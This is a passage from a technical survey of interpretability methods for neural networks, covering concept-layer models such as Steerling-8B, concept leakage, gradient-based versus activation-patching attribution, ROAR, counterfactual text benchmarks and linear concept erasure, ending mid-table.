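The other half of the design concerns concepts. Madsen and colleagues used language models to tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts, and trained a program to label the whole training corpus with them. At each position in a text, Steerling-8B computes a list of 4,096 numbers, h, that an ordinary model would send straight to its output layer. A concept layer first rewrites it as

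h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + (u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …) + ε

Each kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active a named concept is, and Kᵢ is the direction the model has learned for that concept. The second bracket does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns on its own. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once.

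The output layer is linear. It computes the logit for a token y by multiplying h by a list of weights W_y, entry by entry, and adding the results. The logit therefore splits in the same way:

logit of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Suppose "rude service" has an activation of 0.8, and Kᵢ·W_y is 2.5 for the word "terrible". The concept contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the logit, so deleting its term lowers the logit by 2.0. The gradient with respect to the activation is 2.5, and multiplying it by the activation also gives 2.0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 2.0 because the slope never changes, and the Shapley value is 2.0 because the terms do not interact. At this layer, methods based on sensitivity and removal give the same result, as they did for the two investments.

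To tell which word the model would have chosen without a concept, we have to compare the logits of different words. Suppose "terrible" has a logit of 5.0 and "slow" has 4.5. If the concept contributes 2.0 to "terrible" and 1.8 to "slow", deleting it leaves 3.0 and 2.7, and the model still chooses "terrible". If it contributes only 1.0 to "slow", deleting it leaves 3.0 and 3.5, and the model chooses "slow" instead. We can get all of these figures from the split, but not from a list of the top concepts for one word.

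The calculation also requires the analyst to hold the residual fixed. Suppose the named concepts contribute 2.0 to a logit, the unnamed ones 2.5 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 5.0. Deleting the named concepts leaves 3.0. But the residual is by definition h minus everything else, so recomputing it would raise its contribution to 2.5 and restore the logit to 5.0. Anyone could write such an identity for any network and any list of directions, so its exactness is no evidence that the concepts matter. Training has to make them matter, so Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped the residual during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns this point into a possible design requirement called consistency, under which an intervention on a concept should change the logits by the same amount with or without the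 residual.

### What happens before the concept layer

The split starts from the activations and does not explain how the text produced them. That step runs through 32 nonlinear layers and ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Saturation is a problem again here, even though the dispute disappeared in the next layer. The sigmoid of 4.6 is 0.99, and its slope there is only about 0.01. If removing a few words took the sigmoid's input from 4.6 to −4.6, the activation would fall by 0.98, but gradient times distance would predict a fall of 0.09.

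Deleting a concept's term also leaves every other activation unchanged. If "rude service" had been missing from the text, "customer complaint" might have been less active too. The deletion measures the concept's direct effect on the logit and omits any effect through other concepts or earlier layers.

Experiments with steering show how large this gap can be. Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers, which then affects the later layers. They tried this with 72 concepts after pretraining, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for concept expression and text quality. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than naming them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the text quality was far lower (0.97 against 1.59). Steering had particular trouble with less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active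 at any strength. The researchers attribute these problems to the absence of such injections from pretraining, which in their terms is a failure of validity. After they added steering to the training, the scores rose to 1.25 for concept expression and 1.06 for quality.

Suppressing a concept raised another difficulty. Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" made publishing words less likely, but it also made some unrelated words more likely, such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because the direction had been suppressing them. Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only the positive contributions, which is sensible for controlling the output but no longer removes the concept exactly.

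### A removal effect that nobody measured

Madsen and colleagues define an input token's attribution as the effect of removing it, with the mask token standing for absence. But they compute integrated gradients instead, using the mask token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) as the baseline. They say that the path from this baseline to the input runs through states the model was trained on.

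Training covered the ends of the path, but it is much less clear that it covered the points between them. Training included "rude" and the mask, but never a blend of 50% "rude" and 50% mask. For a two-token prompt, the training inputs are like the four corners of a square, with each token either visible or masked. The usual version of integrated gradients moves both tokens together, along the diagonal between opposite corners.

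The published formula doesn't specify whether tokens move one at a time or all together, and this determines whether the problem matters. If one token moves while the others stay visible, completeness guarantees that its score equals the effect of removing it, whatever the model does along the way. The method is then correct but does more computation than necessary, because one run with the token masked would give the same number. If all tokens move together, completeness guarantees only the total, and the unfamiliar points in the middle determine how the method divides it among the tokens. The scores can then differ from removal effects even in a perfectly behaved model, as they did for the product of two features.

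Madsen and colleagues report no comparison of these scores with the effect of actually masking the tokens. Their four measures of interpretability all concern the concept layer. The comparison would be easy to make, and the RoBERTa results are a reason to make it, because masking methods generally beat gradient-based methods there, a group that included integrated gradients. Until someone does, the trained mask token is a good reason to mask tokens in Steerling-8B, but a weaker reason to trust the scores that the model's users see.

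### What it costs

On seven benchmarks, the base version of Steerling-8B averages 51.6%. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, average between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. The gap is wider after instruction training, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with a mean of 45.4% for five comparable models.

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of interpretability on performance from the effect of a smaller training budget. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models in pairs, with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the layer reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. Their largest pairs used less than a hundredth of the computation used for Steerling-8B, and they report no matching model without the concept layer at full size.

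Training a model with masked tokens can hurt its performance. During pretraining, the average share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall around the halfway point and dropped roughly a quarter from their peak. In a later trial, the MMLU score was 28.0% after continued training with about 80% masking, and 41.6% when masking shares were drawn evenly from the whole range.

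According to Madsen and colleagues, concepts account for 89.3% of the output in the final model, which leaves about 11% for the residual. But the 89.3% includes unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of the output comes from named ones. It is also calculated from absolute values. If named concepts contribute +5, unnamed concepts −4 and the residual +1, the logit is 2 and the concepts' share is 90%, yet removing the residual would halve the logit.

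The model also performs worse without its residual. In a trial with 1.5-billion-parameter models, removing it raised the concepts' share to 100% by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Barbiero and colleagues saw a bigger effect in small models trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. Without a residual, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model, and adding a residual closed most of the gap.

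Barbiero and colleagues also examined Steerling-8B. They measured how much of the prediction's response to small input changes lies outside the directions in which the model's most active named concepts respond, on a scale where 0 means none of it. With about 500 concepts, the figure fell below 0.1, compared with above 0.8 for the reasoning that another language model, Qwen2.5, wrote out alongside its answers. This is encouraging, but the analysis left out the unnamed concepts and relied on gradients, so it does not show what deleting those 500 concepts would do. A person also cannot inspect 500 concepts for every token, and keeping only 16 active made the predictions worse.

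### When "sports" also means gender

A concept's contribution can be numerically exact and still mislead if the variable labelled with that concept also carries other information, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Suppose its activation is 0.91 in sports reports about men and 0.95 in reports about women. Later calculations can use that difference, so deleting "sports" also removes information about gender. If the logit for "she" then falls by 1.5, that figure is correct, but "because the text is about sport" is the wrong explanation for it.

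The checks on Steerling-8B might not reveal extra information encoded in a concept's variable. Human raters who saw only the words typical of a concept gave its automatic label an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by people. These ratings support the labels but are weak evidence of what the variables encode. In another check, a language model compared each label with the words the concept promotes most, and the average score was 3.81 out of 5. A list of sporting words would match a sports label even if the variable also encoded gender. A measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. Where they overlap, deleting a named concept may leave a copy of its information among the unnamed ones.

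Researchers have worried about leakage since Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These classifiers first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's beak, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. A user who sees that the model has the beak colour wrong can correct it and get a new prediction.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy. If the best possible classifier given only the true concepts would be right 80% of the time, and the model is right 86% of the time, the extra 6 points must come from information outside the concepts. The measure does not suit a model with a residual, because such a model can legitimately exceed the 80%. The same paper warns that corrections may make a leaky model less accurate, because a correction supplies only the intended information. In the sports example,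 changing 0.95 to 1 would erase the clue to gender.

Corrections work well when the concept variables hold little information beyond the concepts themselves. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises extra information during training, then replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, group by group. Accuracy rose with each group replaced. Models limited to yes-or-no concepts started with far lower accuracy and gained much less from the first few corrections, though they also reached high accuracy eventually. This is evidence that the classifiers use their concepts as intended, but it doesn't test absence, because each correction inserts the true value.

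Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) criticises a popular variant for representing each concept with a long list of numbers, which tends to leak more than a shorter one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies with experiments in which several leaky designs, including that variant, responded to corrections as well as or better than models with very little leakage. This can happen if a correction preserves the leaked information and the information about each concept stays in its own variables. The reply is convincing if the goal is to fix a model's mistakes. It does not help determine whether an output depended on sport, because a correction can improve the prediction while the "sports" variable still contains information about gender.

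## Does the gradient predict what removal does?

Madsen and colleagues did not report how closely their gradient-based scores match the effect of masking tokens. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have made many such comparisons. To find which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, they can either change one part and rerun the model or use a gradient to estimate the effect of the change.

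### Activation patching and attribution patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Jessica". In a second prompt Ashley gives the drink, and the continuation is "Michael". Activation patching measures how much one component of the network contributes to the difference:

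1. Run the model on both prompts and save each component's activation, the numbers it passes on.
2. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the second prompt.
3. Record the change in a chosen score, such as the log-probability of "Jessica".

A component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between words. Attribution patching skips the second step and estimates the change from a gradient. Write a for the component's activation on the first prompt, a′ for its activation on the second, and M for the score as a function of that activation. Then

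activation patching: Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

attribution patching: Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Apart from its sign, Δ is a removal effect with a′ as the baseline, and Δ̂ is gradient times distance. Comparing them directly tests how well a slope predicts the effect of an intervention. The test is on components, however, which need not correspond to any word or concept. The baseline is less artificial than a row of zeros because the network produced it while processing an ordinary text, but the network may never have processed that value together with the rest of the first prompt.

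Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each one.

### How well the two agree

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared attribution patching's gradient-based estimates with the measured effects of patching connections between components. They used a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. A straight line fitted to the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they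 are.

That reading of the slope is doubtful. The slope of an ordinary best-fit line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here the correlation is about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27), which is close to the slope, so the standard deviations are nearly equal and the weak correlation alone explains the slope. Better evidence of overestimation comes from the few connections with the most exaggerated estimates. When Syed and colleagues moved the activations for these connections gradually from a to a′, the score changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight line that followed the initial slope overshot the actual change.

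Despite the poor fit, the estimates identified important connections well. Earlier researchers had identified the subnetworks, or circuits, responsible for three tasks. On two of the three, keeping the connections with the largest estimates recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an automated search that uses activation patching. A gradient can help find important connections even if it predicts their individual effects badly.

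The gradient's prediction also depends on the choice of score. Some researchers use KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It can't be negative and is zero for the unpatched model, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching then predicts no effect for any component.

Agreement can also vary greatly between models that do similar jobs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and altered the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't there, and deleting the text. They patched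 the output of each layer's attention block in the part of the model that generates movements, and checked a selection of layers with activation patching.

The correlation between the gradient's estimates and the measured effects was 0.946 for the model GR00T N1.7, but 0.089 for π0.5, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers reversed directions, the gradient predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 in four of π0.5's layers, while the measured effects were strongly negative, reaching about −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised π0.5's correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain the whole disagreement. GR00T takes in language through dedicated layers, while π0.5 uses attention that it shares with the language model it is built on. Wulff and Cangelosi offer this difference only as a hypothesis for why the correlations differ, because the models differ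 in other ways too.

### Saturation, cancellation and curvature

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses, using Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many of the misses came from attention. An attention head uses vectors called queries and keys to calculate how much weight to give each word available to it, and the weights sum to 1. Saturation also occurs here, inside the network, because when a weight is already close to 1, a small change to a query or key barely moves it, even though replacing the whole vector may send it towards 0.

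They fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

The gradient also missed some components whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by about 5%, the estimate is 2.0 − 2.0 = 0, and the component seems not to matter. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disturbs the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They highlight three neurons that this method found after the plain gradient missed them. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation,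 but the third had no direct effect.

With both repairs, the method is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues evaluated it by counting how many runs it takes to find the most important components. That suits the method's purpose, but they did not test how closely the sizes of its estimates match the measured effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested this on 14 combinations of model and task. Most of the gradient estimate's error came from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Corrections based on local curvature produced errors above 750%.

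Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected estimate = Δ̂ + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

where H contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. In the earlier example of h(t) = t² between 3 and 0, the correction removes the gradient's whole error of 9, because the curvature is constant. The correction takes one more backward pass per component. If the patch is a long one, Zhang and Wang divide it into steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each.

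The table shows some of their results. The error is the average absolute error for the five components with the largest measured effects, given as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the name task, the model must identify who receives something, as in the example with Michael and Jessica. In the date task, it must complete a range of years with a later year.

| Model | Task | Prompts | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
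|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 100 | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 280 | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 50 | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dates | 200 | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 55 | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 55 | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 55 | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was the name task on Pythia-410M, where the patch was so long that the correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

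No version worked well on factual questions. This is odd, because the slopes along the whole path from a to a′ must add up to the measured effect, so smaller steps should eventually remove the error. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients with ten steps along the same path. This left an error of 40.57% on Gemma-2-2B's factual questions, almost the same as the five-step correction, and the two methods also nearly agreed on the other two models with both results. Either the response changes too abruptly for either method to capture, or something other than curvature separates the estimates from the measurement.

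Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and distrust the estimate if the ratio is high. Among 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two-thirds of the flags were false alarms. The check worked for an attention head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by its measured effect but only 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

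### Removing pixels and retraining

The best-known early test for input features, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), compared whole rankings instead of individual effects. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) ranked the pixels of each image with an attribution method, replaced the top-ranked 10% to 90% with the average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. They rated the method higher the more the new network's accuracy fell.

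Retraining the network on altered images addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a ResNet-50 network had an accuracy of 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore happened because the altered images differed from the network's training images, not because information was lost.

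Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. The plain gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, did worse than a single gradient, but averaging their squares or taking their variance did far better than random.

ROAR tests a retrained model, so its apparently poor results for gradients do not show whether the original model's prediction would have changed. Suppose two columns of a table always match the correct answer, and a model reads only the first. An explanation that names the first column is right, since overwriting that column would ruin the model's predictions. But a retrained model can use the second column without losing accuracy, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundancy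 can hide a drop in accuracy and recommended testing the removal of different amounts of the input. In this example, accuracy would fall only once both columns were removed.

A map's ROAR score also depends on the shape of the area it marks as important. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph, neither of which used a model to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 71.0% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed one random rectangle. Scattered gaps leave enough neighbouring pixels to show what was there, while a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head.

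Blurring existing attribution maps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add any information about the model. On ROAD, a variant with a different removal procedure, it improved scores in 78 of 81. Raw gradient maps are speckled, so part of their poor result on ROAR may come from their texture.

*Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* (Yasin, Hare and Marcu, 2024) reports experiments in which gradients did not reliably find the important features, and rejects the assumption that sensitivity and importance are the same. Given the problems with ROAR, the patching experiments are stronger evidence that the two differ, because they compare the gradient with a measured effect in the same model.

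### Why some scores can do no better than guessing

The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* concerns methods that are both complete and *linear*. Completeness, as before, means that the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

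Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but completeness makes their scores depend on the model's behavior at the baseline, which may be a poor guide to its behavior near the input.

Models A and B each have one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A is f(t) = t. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1.2 at t = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at t = 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The example extends by linearity to models with many features, because the other features can contribute nothing.

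The theorem generalises this. Choose an input, a feature, a range of values around the feature's current value, and two ways in which the output might behave over that range, such as rising and falling. Someone sees only the method's scores and has to say which behaviour the model has. In the worst case over all the models allowed,

P(correct if the output rises) + P(correct if the output falls) ≤ 1

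Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so the scores can leave a person no better off than guessing.

This requires the class of possible models to include functions that behave in either of the two ways within the range and can bend freely outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this requirement, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. The scores are informative for linear models.

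At least some baseline values must also lie outside the range, so the theorem does not cover a change all the way to a single baseline. In the example, removing the feature lowers the output by 1 in both models, which matches the score exactly. But with several features, scores can be uninformative about removal too. Integrated gradients gave savings the same score of 1/2 at the bank that requires both a job and savings and at the bank that accepts either, although the effect of removing savings was 1 at the first bank and 0 at the second.

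The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may not behave this badly, so the same paper also runs tests on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and picked 20 examples. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They then checked how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

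Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The gradient always accurately predicts the effect of a small enough change, but a tenth of a pixel's range was evidently not small enough for image classifiers.

The paper's remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the feature does. The analyst tries random values within the range and reports an effect if any of them moves the output that much. This never gives a false alarm, and n runs detect a real effect with a probability of at least

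1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

Five runs are enough to reach 92%. If ten features may change at once, reaching over 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For an applicant who asks about one fact on her form, a single extra run gives the removal effect once the bank has chosen a baseline.

### Screening with gradients, confirming by intervention

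Running the model once per component is impractical when there are billions of components. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend ranking components by attribution patching, then applying activation patching from the top of the list down. Syed and colleagues likewise advise using the gradient first, then ACDC on the connections that remain. Overestimating a component leads to one unnecessary run, but underestimating it is more serious because nobody may ever check it. To limit this risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components that ranked too low to be tested individually. If groups that include a component have about the same effect as groups that don't, its own effect is probably small.

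How many components to check depends on whether the goal is to find the largest effects or to estimate all of them accurately. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied layers of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. With 256 exact measurements per layer, they found nearly all of the ten largest effects. To reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect, they needed to measure 32 neurons for a task on matching verbs to subjects, 2,416 for the name task and 5,664 for factual questions.

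They also used some of the 256 measurements on a sample of neurons from across the whole ranking, rather than measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. They then shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, which lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in the same running time. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the top-ranked neurons alone, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts can also make the estimates worse. On the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, they increased the error in the components' average effects by 52%.

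Screening isn't needed for a loan form with 20 columns, since 21 runs give the effect of removing each column individually. It is useful when there are thousands of candidate features, but it can miss features that substitute for each other, such as a job and savings at the bank that accepts either. Both gradients are zero there, so a screen would discard both features before anyone tried removing them together.

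## Can one concept be changed while everything else stays the same?

An analyst can overwrite one column of a loan form and leave the rest as it was, but changing "rude service" in a review requires rewriting the text, which may change other things too. Any measured effect of the concept depends on how well the rewrite changes that concept alone.

### Reviews rewritten by hand

CEBaB, the source of the earlier figures for how food and service affect BERT's ratings, relies on human editors. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the website OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them, each time making one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) good, bad or unmentioned and leaving the rest alone. This gave 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars.

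A majority of the judges read the edited aspect as intended in 99% of cases. It is harder to say whether anything else changed, because many edits replaced much of the text and nobody labelled properties such as tone or length.

The paper's invented example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", has four stars. The rating falls to two stars if the lobster becomes terrible, but only to three if the review no longer mentions the lobster. BERT's predictions for the real reviews follow the same pattern. Turning praise for the food into complaints lowers the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while deleting the praise lowers it by only 0.82.

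Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by 1.84 stars and BERT's by a similar 1.90. The same change to service raised BERT's ratings more than the human ones, by 1.42 stars compared with 0.98. An explanation of BERT should report 1.42, even though that exaggerates how much service matters to readers.

Because CEBaB contains the edited texts, we can run a model on both versions of a review and compare the measured effect with an explanation method's estimate. Abraham and colleagues measured the error in three ways, by comparing the direction of the effects, their size, or both. Suppose an edit raises the probability of five stars by 0.3 and lowers that of one star by 0.3. An estimate of +0.1 and −0.1 has the right direction but is a third of the size, while an estimate of −0.3 and +0.3 has the right size but the wrong direction.

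A simple baseline performed best overall. To estimate the effect of better service, it picks another diner's review with good service and the same values for the other aspects, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. TCAV and CausaLM both did worse. Of the six other methods, only two matched the baseline on any measure.

But the baseline was given more information than TCAV and CausaLM. It had the change being tested and predictions of all four aspects, while the other two had neither. CausaLM can also estimate only the effect of removing a concept. For a switch from bad to good service, a perfect estimate of removal would be 0.89 stars, while the measured effect of the switch was 1.42. The result shows that the baseline is a good tool when labels are available, but it is weaker evidence about the ideas behind the other methods.

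### Language models as editors

Human editing is expensive, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, used ChatGPT to edit the texts instead. Their prompt names the concept to change and tells the model not to change any concepts that might confound the comparison. They compared this with matching, which, like the baseline above, searches for an existing text to use as the counterfactual. Their own matching method trains a language model to place a review close to its likely counterfactuals and far from texts that differ in the wrong way.

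On CEBaB, ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, and picking a random review with the desired value had an error of 0.66. A much smaller model trained on human edits did slightly better than ChatGPT, at 0.28. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster, but its accuracy depends on the texts in the pool. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool, their matching method's error fell to 0.09.

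They also proposed a weaker requirement than getting the size of each effect right. An explanation is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet this requirement, while any method that uses only observed data can fail it. The proof assumes that the substitute texts give the same average prediction as a real intervention would. Researchers have to test by experiment whether a language model's edits do so, and they can use CEBaB only to test whether those edits resemble the ones people make.

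### Counterfactual texts from a simulated world

In LIBERTy, released in January 2026, Toker and colleagues avoid editing altogether. They write down a causal model of a small artificial world and generate both texts from it:

1. Draw a value for each concept, using an equation that combines the values of its causes with random noise.
2. Draw a persona, such as the applicant's hobbies and motives, and a template that fixes the structure of the text.
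3. Give the concept values, persona and template to GPT-4o, which writes the text with its randomness switched off.
4. To make the counterfactual, set one concept to a new value and keep all the noise, the persona and the template. Recalculate the concepts that depend on the changed one, then have GPT-4o write the text again.

Suppose women have 5 years of work experience and men have 7, plus or minus individual noise. A woman with 6 years has noise of +1, so her male counterpart has 8 years. Their personal statements differ in both sex and experience, because only things that do not depend on sex stay the same.

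Using the same persona and template for both texts in a pair keeps them comparable, while changing them between pairs gives varied texts. If GPT-4o chose its words at random, it might tell a completely different story in the counterfactual. With the randomness off and no persona or template to vary, it would write much the same text for everyone.

Toker and colleagues built three such datasets: interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. They tested explanations of five models. The error score averages the same three kinds of distance as before. The ordering score is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two changes raises an output's probability more, so guessing would score about 0.5.

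| Method | Error, all datasets | Ordering, all datasets | Error, symptoms only | Ordering, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | not tested | not tested | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching method in the table compares texts by the internal representations of a model trained on the same prediction task. The other matching methods had errors of 0.44 to 0.51. Erasure removes a concept from a model's activations. It was run only on the symptom data, where a concept is clearly absent if the patient does not have the symptom. Its scores also leave out GPT-4o, whose activations are not public.

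Language models' edits clearly beat matching on CEBaB but did much worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models edit similarly, by changing as little of the text as possible, so the language model scored well on CEBaB by imitating a human editor. In LIBERTy, the correct counterfactual follows from the causal model, whose equations the language model does not know. Its prompt listed which other concepts might change, but not by how much.

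Part of the gap may come from the difference between direct and total effects. An editor who changes "she" to "he" and leaves the 6 years of experience alone approximates the direct effect of sex, while LIBERTy measures the total effect, which includes the effect of the two extra years of experience. Matching also has an advantage because its candidate texts come from the same artificial world as the correct answers. The results are good evidence that a language model's edits miss a concept's further consequences, but weaker evidence against using such edits to learn how a classifier responds to the concept itself.

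LIBERTy also shows that a total effect can mislead. When sex changed in the personal statements, GPT-4o's probabilities for the applicant's quality moved by 0.208 in total, compared with a true effect of 0.369 in the artificial world. For age, the figures were 0.355 and 0.913. Toker and colleagues suggest that later training to reduce bias may have made GPT-4o less sensitive to such facts. But in this world, sex affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and experience. GPT-4o could have reacted to those alone, so we can't conclude from the 0.208 that it responded to sex itself.

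### Erasing a concept inside the model

Another approach, amnesic probing, leaves the text unchanged and removes the concept from the model's activations partway through the computation, then checks whether the output changes. If the model no longer produces the right verb form after information about singular and plural is removed, it was presumably using that information.

INLP, a common way of doing the erasing, trains a linear classifier to read the property from the activations. The classifier's weights define a direction w, which INLP scales to length 1 and removes:

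new activations = a − (w · a)w

For activations (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), removing the component along w leaves (0, 4). INLP then trains another classifier on what remains and repeats until classifiers can no longer predict the property. LEACE uses a single formula that gives singular and plural subjects the same average activations while changing the activations as little as possible.

LEACE and INLP can both remove too little information about a concept. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the subject is plural exactly when the two activations are equal. Each activation averages 0 for both singular and plural subjects, so LEACE changes nothing. A linear classifier trained in the usual way gives both activations a weight of zero, so INLP has no direction to erase. The network's later, nonlinear layers can still use the two activations together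 to determine whether the subject is plural.

They can also remove too much. In the earlier example of the coloured bars, a model's output equalled its orientation activation, but the learned direction for colour was (0.1, 0.995), which includes a little orientation. For a bar with both activations equal to 1, erasing that direction lowers the output from 1 to about 0.89. If the colour activation is −1 instead, the output rises to about 1.09. The erasure has made the output depend on colour, which it did not do before.

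*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both failures in BERT. The model had to choose the verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The researchers changed BERT's representation of the subject's number (singular or plural), then used separately trained classifiers to read the result. Completeness measures how close the reading of the subject's number comes to the intended one, which is 50–50 for an erasure. Selectivity measures how little the reading of the other noun's number changes. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting.

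| Method | Change to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erased | 0.33 | 0.78 |
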